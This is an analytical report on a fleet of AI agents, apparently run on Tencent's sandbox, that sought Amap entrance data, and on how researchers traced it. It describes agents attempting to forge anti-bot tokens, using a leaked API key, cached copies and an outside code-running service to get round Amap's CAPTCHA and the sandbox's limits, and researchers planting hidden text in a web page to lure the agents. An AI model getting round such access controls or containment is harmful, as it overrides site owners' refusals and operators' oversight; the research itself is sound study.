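At least 74% of the sampled scans ended without an answer, stopping at an empty frame, a login screen, a blank page or a CAPTCHA. The pages written by the agents are harder to classify, because some may have displayed a result while others probably showed only an error.

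字母AI also reports 1,676 successful responses from Amap up to the evening of 5 October, many of them CAPTCHA pages. The wording suggests that the figure is a share of the 35,300 network requests, or about 5%. But if it was counted in the same way as the successes in the six-hour breakdown, it more likely means that 1,676 of the 2,599 submissions, or 64%, got some kind of successful response. Either way, the figure gives little indication of how many answers the agents found.

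The researchers saw entrance shares come back in only five runs:

| Place | Date (UTC) | Reported shares |
|---|---|---|
| Chengdu Zoo | 4 October | North gate 71%, east gate 23%, southeast gate 6% |
| Chengdu Global Center | 4 October | Surface car park 40%, main gate 26% |
| Beijing Wildlife Park | 5 October | Main gate 26% |
| World Park, Beijing | 5 October | East Gate 41%, South Gate 25% |
| Shanghai Museum | 6 October | East building entrance 53%, north gate 39% |

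For 4 October, Perez and colleagues name Chengdu Zoo and mention one other place without naming it. That place must be Chengdu Global Center, a large shopping and office complex, because FintecDaily gives figures for it and the other three successes came later. As noted earlier, it is less certain that the Shanghai Museum result came from the fleet.

The main gate's published 26% share at Beijing Wildlife Park may not be the highest there, so it does not answer the question the agent was apparently asking. At Chengdu Global Center, the main gate also had 26%, but the car park had a much higher share.

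The fleet got answers for five of roughly 216 places, or about 2%. It made 2,599 submissions up to 5 October, around 500 for each answer, which is inefficient for a question that a person can answer by opening a page.

The agents probably succeeded somewhat more than five times, because that count includes only the successes visible on urlquery.net. FintecDaily describes an agent that asked the researchers for data on Mochou Lake Park, waited 45 minutes without a reply and then found the data in a stored copy. Another agent confirmed the number of entrance labels at a scenic spot and said the figure matched what it had obtained through an independent channel. If agents could reach stored copies without going through urlquery.net, some runs may have succeeded without leaving a public trace. Other agents may have given up and submitted a guess.

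### Whether the agents got past Amap's protection

Accounts of whether the agents bypassed anti-bot protections seem to conflict. Eicher and colleagues write that the agents tried, "sometimes successfully", to bypass anti-bot protections and find test answers. But a Reuters story in The Straits Times says the same group found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main anti-bot safeguards, and Antipov writes that the researchers could not confirm a successful bypass.

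The agents did not have to defeat Amap's safeguards to get the data. Amap checks visitors who request a page from it, but it cannot check someone who reads a copy stored by another company. The agent that got the Chengdu Zoo figures from Jina bypassed the tokens and the CAPTCHA this way. Using the leaked API key also avoided them, because the API controls access separately.

It is unclear whether the other four answers came from stored copies. 钛媒体 reports that all five came through Jina, but Jina can also fetch a fresh page when it has no stored copy. If it did so here, Amap's checks must have let Jina's automated browser load the page, though still not because an agent had forged a token.

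The full report's wording describes the outcome, in which an automated visitor obtained a figure that Amap tries to withhold from them. The Reuters wording describes the mechanism and is more useful for judging what the agents could do. The attempts to forge tokens were technically ambitious, but all appear to have failed. The successful runs depended on a public service. Stronger tokens would not have helped Amap much against a page reader that already had a copy.

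On Tencent's side, the researchers likewise found no sign that the agents had escaped from their sandbox. According to 钛媒体, all their traffic left through the proxy that the sandbox's operator had provided. No agent is known to have broken the sandbox's isolation or taken control of the machine it ran on. FintecDaily quotes Elasky as writing that the incident again shows AI agents can escape evaluation environments, but that is true only in a loose sense.

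The sandbox may have contained the agents less well than its operator expected. It restricted programs running inside it but allowed requests to public websites, including urlquery.net, which would run a program for anyone who submitted one. The agents could therefore run code on an outside machine, free of the sandbox's restrictions, using only connections the operator had allowed. 字母AI similarly wrote that the way out had not been shut tightly.

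### Whether this was scraping

Some coverage suggests that the agents were collecting Amap's data on a large scale. FintecDaily accuses them in its headline of secretly crawling Amap for 11 days, and its article describes extensive automated collection of locations, entrances and users' navigation preferences. Downing's headline about pulled data gives a similar impression.

"Scraping" is an accurate word for what the agents did if it means any automated extraction of data from web pages. The agents were programs that tried to extract figures from Amap's pages and continued after Amap had refused. Website owners can object before someone has copied a large part of a database.

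岳 reports that the researchers saw specific queries and no bulk download of map data, which does not fit the usual meaning of scraping, copying many records to use or sell them. Each run dealt with one place, and the daily record contains 216 places, a plausible size for a set of test questions. The agents would also accept a month-old figure, which would be an odd choice for a company building a competing map. 钛媒体 concludes that the data had almost no commercial value.

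Amap has a commercial reason to protect this kind of information. It bases its popular rankings of restaurants and other local businesses on where users navigate, and it has begun to sell access to its data. At a recent Alibaba cloud conference, it presented a platform that gives AI agents access to more than 80 million places and information such as how busy an area is. A rival might be able to build something similar with navigation data for millions of places, but it could do very little with the entrance shares of five.

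The number of requests also makes bulk collection an unlikely explanation. The 35,300 or more requests recorded up to 5 October average roughly 160 for each place and about 7,000 for each known answer. A company that wanted Amap's database would have needed a far more efficient method to copy even one city.

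## How the activity was traced to Tencent

### Host, operator and model

The claim that the fleet "came from Tencent" can mean three things. Tencent may have been the host, whose machines the agents ran on. It may have been the operator, which set the questions, started the runs and decided which websites the sandbox could reach. Or it may have developed the model the agents used. One company can fill all three roles, but if a bank rented Tencent's servers to test an American company's model, Tencent would be only the host.

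Press accounts often conflated where the agents ran with who operated them or which model they used. 岳 wrote that the researchers had found the agents "came from Tencent", but later in the same article gave the narrower finding that the environment the agents ran in was connected with Tencent. The summary of Downing's article says the proxy's name points to Tencent's Hunyuan models, although a proxy's name cannot identify a model. Slashdot's summary of TechCrunch's story was more careful, describing agents "apparently running on Tencent infrastructure", which is a claim only about the host. FintecDaily reported on 15 October that the agents ran on Tencent's infrastructure but that the evidence could not confirm that Tencent operated them.

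The agents left technical traces, such as network addresses and the name of a proxy, that provide evidence about who hosted and operated them. The researchers could learn very little about the model from these traces, so they looked at the agents' labels and the style of their code.

### The inboxes

The tracing started with Webhook.site, where the agents had created inboxes for their results. The site records the IP address used to create each inbox, and the researchers could read that record along with the inbox's contents. An IP address is a number used to route replies across the internet. Public registers list the company that holds each block of addresses. In this case the company was Tencent, and the servers were in Hong Kong.

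The IP address used to create an inbox is more useful for tracing the activity than the IP addresses the results came from. A program running in urlquery.net's browser sends its result from urlquery.net's machines, and anyone who learns an inbox's address can write to it from anywhere, as someone did on 5 October to leave the warning about the preliminary report. Neither affects the record of who created the inbox.

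On 4 October, Perez and colleagues found that 14 of the 15 Amap inboxes they could read had a creator address at Tencent Cloud. By the next day the count was 17 out of 17, according to FintecDaily. The one exception in the first count is missing from the second. That inbox may have expired, since free inboxes last only a week, or the researchers may have decided that it belonged to someone else.

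The agents kept creating inboxes from Tencent's addresses after the report came out. The record for one inbox, created on the afternoon of 5 October, also includes the name of the software that made the request, a common Python library for contacting websites. This suggests that a program rather than a person with a browser created the inbox, as one would expect of an agent in a sandbox.

This is good evidence that Tencent hosted at least the runs that used inboxes. Some programs instead sent their results back in a page title or the address of a web request, and left no creator record. The researchers could connect those runs to the others only through the task, the tags and the code.

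The inboxes are much weaker evidence about the operator. A cloud company rents servers to anyone who pays, and the public registers list the cloud company, not its customers. A customer may also use a rented server only to relay traffic that starts somewhere else. WIRED has reported on unexplained bot traffic through Tencent's network, and knowing the network was not enough to identify who was behind it. Finding more inboxes would not have helped identify the operator, because all 17 would have had Tencent addresses even if a single customer had run the whole fleet on Tencent's servers.

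The Hong Kong location is weak evidence of who the operator was. Hong Kong lies outside mainland China's filtering of foreign websites, so it would be a sensible place for any operator to run a browsing test that needs services such as urlquery.net.

### The name of the proxy

When a program requests a web page, it also sends header lines describing such things as the software it uses. A proxy that passes the request on can add a "Via" line to record that it did so. *HTTP Response Header* (2023), a guide from the hosting company Server.HK, gives the example "Via: 1.1 proxy.example.com (Apache/2.4.7)". This line contains the version of the web protocol, the proxy's name and, in brackets, a comment that usually identifies the proxy's software. If a request passes through several proxies, each can add an entry, which helps engineers find where something went wrong.

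The agents' code sometimes contacted an inbox directly from the sandbox, without using urlquery.net's browser. FintecDaily reports that each of these requests carried a Via line ending in "(hysandbox-ats)". "Ats" stands for Apache Traffic Server, a free proxy program. The program normally puts its own name in the brackets, so somebody must have changed the setting.

Apache Traffic Server can also add a string of letters to the line. Its *Via Header Decoder* explains that the letters record how the proxy dealt with a request, such as whether it looked for a stored copy and whether there was an error. They could help an engineer repair the proxy but don't show who owns it, so the researchers had only the name to identify the owner.

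If the direct requests were encrypted, as requests to Webhook.site normally are, the Via line suggests that the proxy was part of the sandbox's own set-up rather than a relay that the traffic happened to pass through. Encryption stops machines along the way from reading or changing a request, so a proxy can add a line only if it decrypts the request first. That normally requires whoever built the sandbox to configure it to trust the proxy. One agent later gave the researchers a similar description of its sandbox.

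On 30 September, agents working on a statistics website unrelated to Amap used two inboxes with Tencent creator addresses, and both inboxes received requests with the same hysandbox-ats mark. 字母AI reports that the agents worked on various tasks from the same sandbox on at least six days. The sandbox was apparently a general platform for running agents, which fits a testing programme better than a project to collect Amap's data. But a general platform may have several users, so two tasks behind the same proxy may have had different operators.

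The clue's main weakness is that the name is free text. Whoever configures a proxy can call it anything, and a program can add a false Via line to its own request. Someone who wanted to blame Tencent could have faked the name, but they would have had to do so consistently, from Tencent's own servers, in requests to temporary inboxes that they had little reason to think anyone would read. A coincidence is easier to imagine, which is why the certificate matters. "Hysandbox" does not contain Tencent's name, and another company could have chosen it for its own reasons.

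### The certificate

Tencent obtained a certificate for names under hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com on 18 August, 41 days before the first batch of Amap scans, according to FintecDaily. A certificate is a file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real owner of a web address and set up an encrypted connection. Browsers accept certificates from certificate authorities, organisations they trust to make checks before issuing them.

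The certificate authority has to check that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking them to add a particular entry to the domain's DNS records. An outsider cannot do this, because only the people who manage the domain can edit its records.

Tencent's certificate was a wildcard, issued for `*.hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com`. The asterisk stands for any name, so one certificate covers every address directly under that domain. This would be convenient for a platform that gives each sandbox or service its own address, but companies also use wildcards for many other purposes.

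Outsiders can find certificates like this because certificate authorities record the ones they issue in public logs. Cloudflare Radar, a site that displays these logs, has an entry for a different Tencent wildcard certificate, on the domain gcloudcs.com. The entry lists the holder as Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems Company Limited. An authority includes a company's name only after checking the company's identity as well as its control of the domain.

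This further step is important for a domain like tencent-cloud.com because anyone can register an unused domain that contains a famous company's name, and fraudsters often do. Control of the domain alone would not show that Tencent was behind it. The accounts agree that Tencent held the certificate, and 岳 writes that the company also owns the domain.

The certificate is therefore strong evidence that Tencent had something called "hysandbox" before the fleet appeared. It is only indirect evidence that the agents' proxy belonged to the same system, because the only link between them is that both used this unusual word. But the requests with that word also came from Tencent's addresses, and one of Tencent's customers is very unlikely to have picked the same name independently. An imitator could have copied it from the public logs, though that would again require a deliberate plan to frame Tencent.

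The certificate is not evidence of who was using the sandboxes in late September, because Tencent would need one whether it rented the platform to customers or kept it for its own staff.

### The "Hy" prefix

The letters "Hy" stand for Hunyuan in names such as Hy4, but in another company's system they could stand for "hybrid" or somebody's initials, so they are weak evidence on their own. In a name under a Tencent domain, Hunyuan is the most natural reading.

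Even if that reading is correct, the name is better evidence of who built the sandbox than of who used it, because a system often keeps its name when other teams start using it. The person close to Tencent quoted by 观察者网 said the fleet belonged to a temporary study by an evaluation research team separate from Hunyuan's developers. That team could have borrowed the developers' sandbox, which would explain why a sandbox with Hunyuan's prefix ran agents that, by Tencent's account, did not use Hunyuan's models.

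As another explanation, 字母AI argues that if the models came from other developers, Tencent must have been testing whether the sandbox could contain agents that met resistance from a real website. This is possible, but the article offers no direct evidence for it. Tencent also had a more ordinary reason to test other developers' models, which was to compare them with its own.

### Dates in the scan tags

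The agents tagged many of their scans, and some of the tags contained a date. Perez and colleagues noticed that tags from late in the UTC day carried China's date. urlquery.net's records use UTC, and China is eight hours ahead, so the date changes there at 16:00 UTC. For example, the first 20 scans ran at 20:57 UTC on 28 September, which was 04:57 on 29 September in Beijing.

The precision of the time zone estimate depends on the hour of each tag. If a tag from hour *t* of the UTC day carries the next day's date, the clock that dated it must be at least 24 − *t* hours ahead of UTC. Such a tag from 21:00 UTC would show only that the clock was at least three hours ahead, which would fit Moscow as well as Beijing. One from 16:10 would show that it was at least 7 hours and 50 minutes ahead. Tags from just before 16:00 that still carry the UTC date would set an upper limit of a little over eight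 hours.

Even an offset of exactly eight hours ahead of UTC would not single out China, because Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia keep the same time. The full report is more cautious about this than the preliminary one. Eicher and colleagues write that the agents' calendars "suggest an East Asian timezone".

A date in a tag also doesn't show where the operator was. An operator can set a server's clock to any time zone, and a model may take the date from its instructions instead of a clock. An operator anywhere might have chosen Chinese time because the questions were about Chinese parks and museums.

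This clue is most useful as evidence against an American AI company being behind the fleet. That suspicion was reasonable because every earlier public case attributed to a particular AI company had involved an American one. Perez and colleagues also note that the Amap scans began three days after OpenAI disclosed that it had paused tool use by its most capable models. The pause makes those models unlikely candidates, but it did not apply to OpenAI's weaker models or to other companies. The dates do not help distinguish Tencent from its customers, since many of them presumably use Chinese time too.

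### The possible link to Hy-LifeSearch

The Swarmchasers tentatively connect the Amap questions with Hy-LifeSearch, an internal search benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to compare models). According to 钛媒体, Tencent lists Hy-LifeSearch in its model card, a document describing a new model and how it performed, for the preview version of Hy4, released in late August.

If they are right, this would be better evidence about the operator than a network address, because a customer renting Tencent's servers would not normally have access to Tencent's unpublished test questions. The name "LifeSearch" also fits, since it suggests searches about everyday life, and asking which gate of a zoo most people use is that sort of question.

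However, Tencent has not published the benchmark's contents, so outsiders cannot compare its questions with the fleet's. Any company building an assistant for Chinese users might want to test similar searches. The cancer statistics task from the same sandbox also does not seem to be a question about everyday life, so at least some of the agents' work probably belonged to another test.

A link to Hy-LifeSearch would not show that the agents used a Hunyuan model, because a developer has to run other models on a benchmark to judge its own model's performance. The use of a benchmark with Hunyuan's prefix would therefore be consistent with Tencent's later statement that it was evaluating third-party models.

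### Could a customer have run the fleet?

The main rival explanation is that Tencent supplied the machines and a customer ran the agents. The customer could have rented ordinary servers and built its own sandbox on them, or used a ready-made sandbox platform that Tencent ran as a service. The clues fit one of these versions much better than the other.

| Clue | A Tencent team ran the fleet | A customer built its own sandbox | A customer used Tencent's sandbox platform |
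|---|---|---|---|
| Inboxes created from Tencent Cloud | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Proxy named hysandbox-ats | Expected | Needs coincidence or imitation | Expected |
| Tencent's certificate for hysandbox | Expected | Would be unrelated to the fleet | Expected |
| Dates on an East Asian clock | Expected | Fits a customer in the region | Fits a customer in the region |
| Questions from Hy-LifeSearch, if confirmed | Expected | Very unlikely | Unlikely |

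The proxy name and the certificate together make it unlikely that the activity came from a customer who had rented a bare server. Such a customer would have had no reason to give the proxy a name that Tencent had reserved for its own use a few weeks earlier.

It is harder to rule out that the agents belonged to a customer of a platform Tencent ran. Their traffic would have had the same addresses, the same proxy name and the same certificate in the background. The range of tasks would also fit, because a platform with many customers would handle unrelated work. Only the link to Hy-LifeSearch clearly counts against this explanation, and it is the least certain of the clues.

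The prefix is some evidence that a Tencent team ran the fleet. Hunyuan develops models and needs sandboxes to train and test them, so the simplest explanation of the name is an internal platform. But companies often turn internal systems into products. The technical evidence alone made it likely, but not certain, that Tencent operated the fleet, and FintecDaily was right to include that caveat.

The public traces could not settle who ran the agents. Tencent was in a much better position to do so, since a cloud company can normally look up which account used a server at a given time. It settled the question on 16 October, when it acknowledged that the agents belonged to an evaluation.

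### From "likely" to "consistent with"

The preliminary report described the activity as "likely from Tencent Hy", which claims much more than that Tencent hosted it. "Hy" refers to both the unit and its models, so a reader could take the phrase to identify the host, the operator and the unit. The evidence available that day was good for the host and reasonable for the operator, but for the unit it was largely a two-letter prefix.

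In the full report, Eicher and colleagues changed both the strength of the claim and its subject. They state as fact that the agents' code ran in a sandbox on Tencent Cloud, then describe the sandbox, not the agents, as "consistent with Tencent Hunyuan's infrastructure". This means the evidence does not contradict a link to Hunyuan, though it may also fit a rival explanation. Under the new wording, Hunyuan could have built the sandbox and another team could have used it.

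The researchers may have become more cautious partly because of what the person close to Tencent told them, as well as because they had reconsidered the technical clues. By 14 October, that person had told them that the models and the team were not Hunyuan's. The full report includes this account, and repeating the earlier attribution beside it would have been odd.

Two days later, Tencent said publicly that it had used the agents to evaluate third-party models, which supported the researchers' conclusion about who operated them. The company disputed the connection with Hunyuan, and The Straits Times reported that Tencent's Hunyuan unit said the activity did not originate from its models. The reported statement does not deny that the sandbox was Hunyuan's, so it does not contradict the more careful claim in the full report. The claim about the separate team relies on the anonymous source.

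Coverage of the statement again confused the host with the model. 韦 (2026) reported in the Beijing News article *智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？* that the activity came from an evaluation of third-party models "and not from Tencent Cloud". The Chinese translation of the statement in 字母AI's article has "Tencent Hunyuan" instead of "Tencent Cloud", which agrees with The Straits Times, so the Beijing News version is probably a mistake. Taken literally, it would mean that Tencent denied hosting the agents, the claim for which the researchers had the strongest evidence.

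## Which AI model the agents ran on

Tencent's acknowledgement settled who operated the agents, but the evidence about which model they used conflicts. Some agents labelled their work "claude", the name of the American company Anthropic's models. Their code looked more like code written by two Chinese models, GLM, from the Beijing company Zhipu, and Tencent's own Hy4. Tencent says none of its Hunyuan models was involved, which would rule out Hy4.

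### The "claude" labels

Perez and colleagues found 211 scans with a "claude" label. The first dates from 23:36 UTC on 30 September, and 202 are from 4 October, when they made up about 11% of the day's scans. 钛媒体 gives a later figure of 19%, which is a share of the agents' tags rather than of all scans. The two figures are compatible if the agents tagged only about half of their scans.

Far fewer than 211 runs may have used the name, because one run could put the same label on many scans. The fleet scanned each place about 8.5 times on 4 October. At that rate, two dozen runs could have produced all 202 labels from that day.

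A label also adds little evidence beyond an agent's own statement about what it is. Eicher and colleagues report that if Claude has already named itself in a conversation (the record of instructions, commands and results that a model reads before each step), it goes on to use the name in its tags. If other models do the same, a model that mistakenly called itself Claude early in a run could label every later scan "claude".

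Some agents also told the researchers that they were Claude or were running in Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. The preliminary report calls the fleet "almost certainly not Claude", while the full report says only that the agents using the name are "likely mistaken".

### Comparing code style

The researchers relied mainly on the agents' code. Language models, like people, have programming habits. A model may favour certain variable names, comment on every step or handle errors in a particular way. To identify a model from these habits, investigators typically give each candidate similar tasks many times, record how often each habit appears, and check which candidate's pattern best fits the unknown programs. The Swarmchasers' comparison included Claude, Hy4 and GLM, and the fleet's code was closest to the last two.

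A coding habit helps identify a model only to the extent that it is more common in that model's code than in other models' code. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a certain style of comment appears in 60% of Hy4's programs, 50% of GLM's and 5% of Claude's. Finding it in an unknown program would multiply the odds of Hy4 over Claude by 12, but the odds of Hy4 over GLM by only 1.2. A comparison can therefore be good evidence against one model and nearly useless for choosing between two others, which seems to be roughly the situation here, since the closest matches came from two different companies.

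Even the case against Claude could be weaker than it looks. This kind of comparison always produces a closest match, including when the right model is not among the candidates. Some agents copied earlier programs, so the fleet's programs were not independent samples. The programs also had to do the same unusual job, often while fitting inside a web address, which leaves less room for personal style than ordinary programming does.

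A model's choices also depend on the language and instructions it is given. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*, put the same 60 questions about developer tools to GLM-5.2, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In English, the three models' answers were mostly the same, and Western tools made up about 96% of their main choices, but the answers changed when the questions were in Chinese. A fair test of the fleet's code would therefore need to run each candidate model in the language the original agents used and, ideally, with the same software.

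Other kinds of fingerprint can match models well under good conditions. The method in *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies a model from its one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". Most models give the same popular answers, but each has some unusual ones that it tends to repeat. With forty answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases, compared with about 1% for guessing.

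Closely related models are harder to tell apart. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that identifies models from sequences of whole numbers they produce. It matched 701 of 756 answers (93%) to the correct model out of 51. But it mistook GLM-5.2 for GLM-5.3 in 58% of single answers, and half the time when given five answers. For one pair of Google models, the error rate rose from 57% to 78% as the number of answers grew. More data does not help much if the method's profiles of two models are nearly the same, so a larger collection of the fleet's programs would not necessarily show which version of a model wrote them.

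The test designers could also choose their questions, an advantage the Swarmchasers lacked because they had to work with whatever programs the agents submitted. The Swarmchasers' comparison makes Claude less likely, but it is too weak to identify Hy4 or GLM as the model behind the fleet.

### Why a model gives another model's name

A language model cannot reliably look up its own name, so it gives the name that its training and current instructions make most likely. Developers usually train a model to give the right name, but the training text also contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT or Claude, and the model may give one of those names instead. A wrong name can be more likely if a developer trains the model directly on another model's answers, because some of those answers may contain the other model's name.

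It is common for AI models to misstate who made them. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models claimed to come from a developer other than their own. Four of these named Anthropic. They came from the Allen Institute for AI and Prime Intellect in the United States, Mistral in France and ByteDance in China, so the problem is not limited to Chinese models. The paper suggests that text from the best-known laboratories is responsible. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial conversations to test whether models would keep to their own identity. Those that misstated their maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Because the test was designed to provoke errors, it is better evidence of which companies models name than of how often they make the mistake unprompted.

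ZenMux's *Data Explorer* has the most relevant figures for Tencent. It gives the results of asking 48 models "Who are you?" in ten languages. About 8% of the 50,700 answers named another company. The table shows some of the Chinese models, with one of Anthropic's for comparison.

| Model | Developer | Correct in all languages | Correct in simplified Chinese | Named Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
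| Hy3-preview | Tencent | 32.2% | 98.2% | 29.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | 64.2% | 94.5% | 0.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Prime | Zhipu | 98.5% | 98.0% | 0.1% |
| LongCat 2.5 Preview | Meituan | 9.8% | 55.0% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 88.4% | 93.6% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When ZenMux asked Hy3-preview, an earlier Tencent model, who made it, the model named Anthropic almost as often as Tencent. This makes it quite believable that a Hunyuan model would write "claude" in a tag. But Hy3-preview nearly always answered correctly in simplified Chinese, the language the agents probably received their questions in. An agent working on a Chinese question may still write its code and tags in English, and Hy3-preview was right only 59% of the time in English. ZenMux did not test Hy4, and answering a direct question about identity is different from making up a tag during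 other work.

Tencent's use of Claude may explain Hy3-preview's errors. According to The Information's *Tencent’s New Model Shows Improvement, Partly Thanks to Anthropic*, Tencent employees used Claude to help evaluate and fine-tune Hy3 (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples). If some of those examples contained text written by Claude, Hy3 could have learned Claude's name from them, but The Information does not report that any did.

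Models that reason before answering seem to identify themselves more accurately. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials. Two older non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were less sure, and were more easily confused about whether they were Claude than about whether they were each other. Reasoning may not be enough, though. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hunyuan Hy3, integrates model across multiple products* (2026) describes the finished Hy3 as a reasoning model, yet its preview version had one of the worst records in ZenMux's test.

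The name may also have come from the agents' system prompt, the text that an agent's software normally gives the model at the start of each run to set its role and explain how to use its tools. According to 字母AI, the researchers raised the possibility that this prompt contained the words "you are Claude Code". Developers can connect Claude Code to another company's model, which may then take its name from the prompt. An agent that said it was running in Claude Code could therefore have named its software correctly even if its model was not Claude.

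### Mistake or deception

Some coverage treats the agents' use of the name Claude as dishonest. 字母AI writes that the agents made things up, including that they were Claude. The Reuters story in The Straits Times connects the incident with separate research showing that Chinese agents can "misrepresent their identity", which could easily lead readers to conclude that the Amap agents used the labels as a disguise.

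The evidence does not show that the agents lied about being Claude. To lie, an agent would have to call itself Claude to mislead someone while having better information about what it was. Nobody outside Tencent has seen the agents' reasoning, so deception cannot be ruled out. But the labels began four days before the preliminary report, when the agents had little reason to expect an audience. Most of the scans did not carry the name, so it would have been a poor disguise, and no one has explained how it would have helped an agent get an entrance share from Amap. An error learned in training or a line in the system prompt explains the labels without any intent to deceive.

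Downing wrote in the headline that some runs "labeled themselves" claude. This is accurate, but the label does not prove that those runs used Claude.

### The remaining candidates

If the agents ran on third-party models, as Tencent says, the resemblance to Hy4 was misleading. GLM would then be the most obvious candidate, because its code was also close to the fleet's. The two newer GLM models in ZenMux's test almost never named Anthropic, which is slight evidence against GLM, but this would not count against it if the agents' system prompt mentioned Claude Code.

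Tencent's statement does not rule out Claude, which is also a third-party model for Tencent. Anthropic does not offer its services to companies in China, but The Information's report suggests that Tencent employees had access anyway. The evidence that the model was not Claude therefore comes mainly from the code. The model could also have come from a developer outside the comparison. Meituan's LongCat, for example, also often identifies itself as an Anthropic model, though nothing links it to the fleet.

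Tencent's statement is the only evidence that the agents did not run on Hy4, and the company has an interest in not having its own model linked to them. Developers that test rivals' models often run their own on the same questions for comparison. Tencent's account may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

The agents could have been running on several models at once. An evaluation of "third-party models" would normally test more than one on the same questions, and the agents did return to some places on different days. But repeated attempts by a single model would look much the same. Eicher and colleagues presume that the agents shared an architecture, which fits one model or a few related ones better than a comparison of many different models.

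A mixed fleet would also complicate the code comparison. If most runs used GLM and a few used Claude, the programs taken together would still look like GLM's. The researchers' judgement that "the fleet" was not Claude could then be right about most runs but wrong about those labelled Claude. Comparing the code from the labelled runs with the rest would help test this. If only the labelled runs' code matched Claude's, the labels would be more credible. If all the code looked alike, the labels would more likely be mistaken.

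Outsiders could also try to reproduce the behaviour. Tencent released Hy4 Preview with open weights on 29 August, so anyone with enough computing power can run it (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Hy4 Preview*). Researchers could give Hy4, GLM and Claude the same entrance questions, with and without a prompt that mentions Claude Code, and count how often each writes "claude" in a tag, though they would still have to guess at the original instructions.

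Tencent could answer the question by publishing the system prompt and its record of which model handled each run. The models' developers may also have records of the requests if Tencent used their APIs, but only Tencent would have them if it ran downloaded copies on its own servers.

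## The researchers' messages with the running agents

The Swarmchasers also tried to learn more about the fleet by asking its agents. On 7 October, they exchanged messages with several agents through a web service they had set up for the purpose and advertised in hidden text on the page of their preliminary report.

### The note and the code comment

Perez and colleagues record that a third party left a note in one of the agents' inboxes on 5 October, telling the operator to move to new servers. This is the first known message to the fleet from an outsider. The writer's motive is unclear. Moving would have made the fleet harder to trace, so the note could have been sincere advice, but it could also have been a joke.

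The operator seems to have ignored the note, but some agents may have read it. Their programs later sent results to the same inbox, so an agent that downloaded the inbox's contents to collect a result would probably also have received the note, which referred to the preliminary report. An agent could also have found the report through an ordinary web search, because the report mentioned Amap, several of the places and some of the percentages the agents wanted.

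According to 钛媒体, two days after the preliminary report came out, the researchers found a code comment (a note in a program that the computer ignores) containing the word "fleet" in one of the agents' inboxes. "Fleet" was the researchers' own name for the agents, and Eicher and colleagues write that the message "seemed to confirm" that agents had become aware of the report. The comment is weak evidence by itself, since the word is common and an outsider had already written to one inbox. 钛媒体 notes that the team could not be certain who wrote it. The agents' response to the researchers' next step made it much more believable that the agents were reading the report.

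### The hidden offer

The researchers added hidden text to the preliminary report. FintecDaily describes it as white text placed outside the visible part of the page. People reading the page in a browser would not see it, but tools that fetch pages for language models often extract all the text, visible or not. According to 字母AI, the hidden text advertised a free public AI that could operate a computer and look up data on Amap.

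This technique resembles prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in a web page for a model to follow. The researchers' text made an offer rather than giving a command, but it relied on the same weakness. A model receives a page as one stretch of text and may have no reliable way to tell which parts to distrust.

The researchers ran the service together with a Claude agent. It gave map data to at least one of the agents that wrote to it, but the researchers deceived the agents about who was behind the service and why they were offering it. Eicher and colleagues label everything sent from the researchers' side "Us" in the exchange they published, so readers cannot tell which messages a person wrote and which, if any, came from Claude.

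About ten requests arrived, all for Amap data on places that included Chengdu Zoo and World Park in Beijing. An update to the preliminary report had already given World Park's figures, so an agent that asked about the park had either missed them or was checking them.

Accounts of the timing differ. 字母AI writes that the researchers added the text on 7 October, received the first message the same day and found ten messages the next morning. FintecDaily also reports ten messages the next morning but gives no date. 钛媒体 puts the first request on the third night. The timestamps in the full report show a conversation already under way at 22:21 UTC on 7 October (06:21 on 8 October in Beijing), which fits 字母AI's version best. If the researchers had hidden the text on 6 October and received the first request on the third night, that request would probably have come after this conversation. In either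 case, the researchers questioned the agents only near the end of the activity, three days after its peak.

### The exchange of 7 October

Eicher and colleagues published part of a conversation with an agent they identify as 6c22cd77. At 22:21 UTC, the researchers asked it in Chinese which model it was and whether it was communicating with other agents. Just under seven minutes later, it replied that it was an automated research agent. It said its operator was verifying public map data, the number of entrance labels Amap shows for a scenic spot, and would use the number only to answer a factual question, with nothing sensitive involved. In the published extract, the agent did not name its model or mention other agents.

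The reply supports the researchers' inference from the scans that each run was trying to answer one factual question about one place. It also mentions counting labels, a detail the agent is unlikely to have copied from the preliminary report, which described the task as finding entrance shares.

The researchers replied 82 minutes later. They thanked the agent, gave it results for three points it wanted to verify and asked about the environment it was running in. Their message included the standard commands `uname -a`, which prints the machine's name and details of its operating system, and `ps aux`, which lists the programs running on it. They asked the agent to remove confidential information, such as keys, passwords and cookies, from the output.

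The agent again answered within seven minutes. It confirmed that there were six labels and said that the data matched what it had obtained through an "independent channel" and that its task was complete. It disclosed that it was running in a restricted cloud sandbox, which it called "Tencent hysandbox", with no direct connection to the public internet, and that its traffic went out through a man-in-the-middle (MITM) proxy, which can decrypt the traffic passing through it. The agent declined, on security grounds, to describe its processes, routes or network configuration. It thanked the researchers at the beginning and end of the message.

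The published exchange lasted 96 minutes, and the agent spent most of that time waiting for the researchers. By comparison, a typical run on 4 October was probably visible on urlquery.net for less than 15 minutes. The agent, or the software managing its run, must have kept checking for an answer or come back to look for one.

### What the other agents claimed

字母AI reports that most of the agents refused when the researchers asked them to run particular commands. The agents all knew they were in a sandbox, but some thought they were taking part in an evaluation or a benchmark, and others thought they were answering a user's question.

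Tencent's statement of 16 October, reported by The Straits Times, supports the first group. The others may still have described their instructions accurately. A test question can be worded exactly like a user's, and a tester has good reason not to mention the test, since a model may behave differently when told it is being tested. The agents may therefore have disagreed because they interpreted similar instructions differently, rather than because they had different tasks or some were lying.

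Some agents also said they were Claude, but this is no better evidence than the "claude" labels on the scans.

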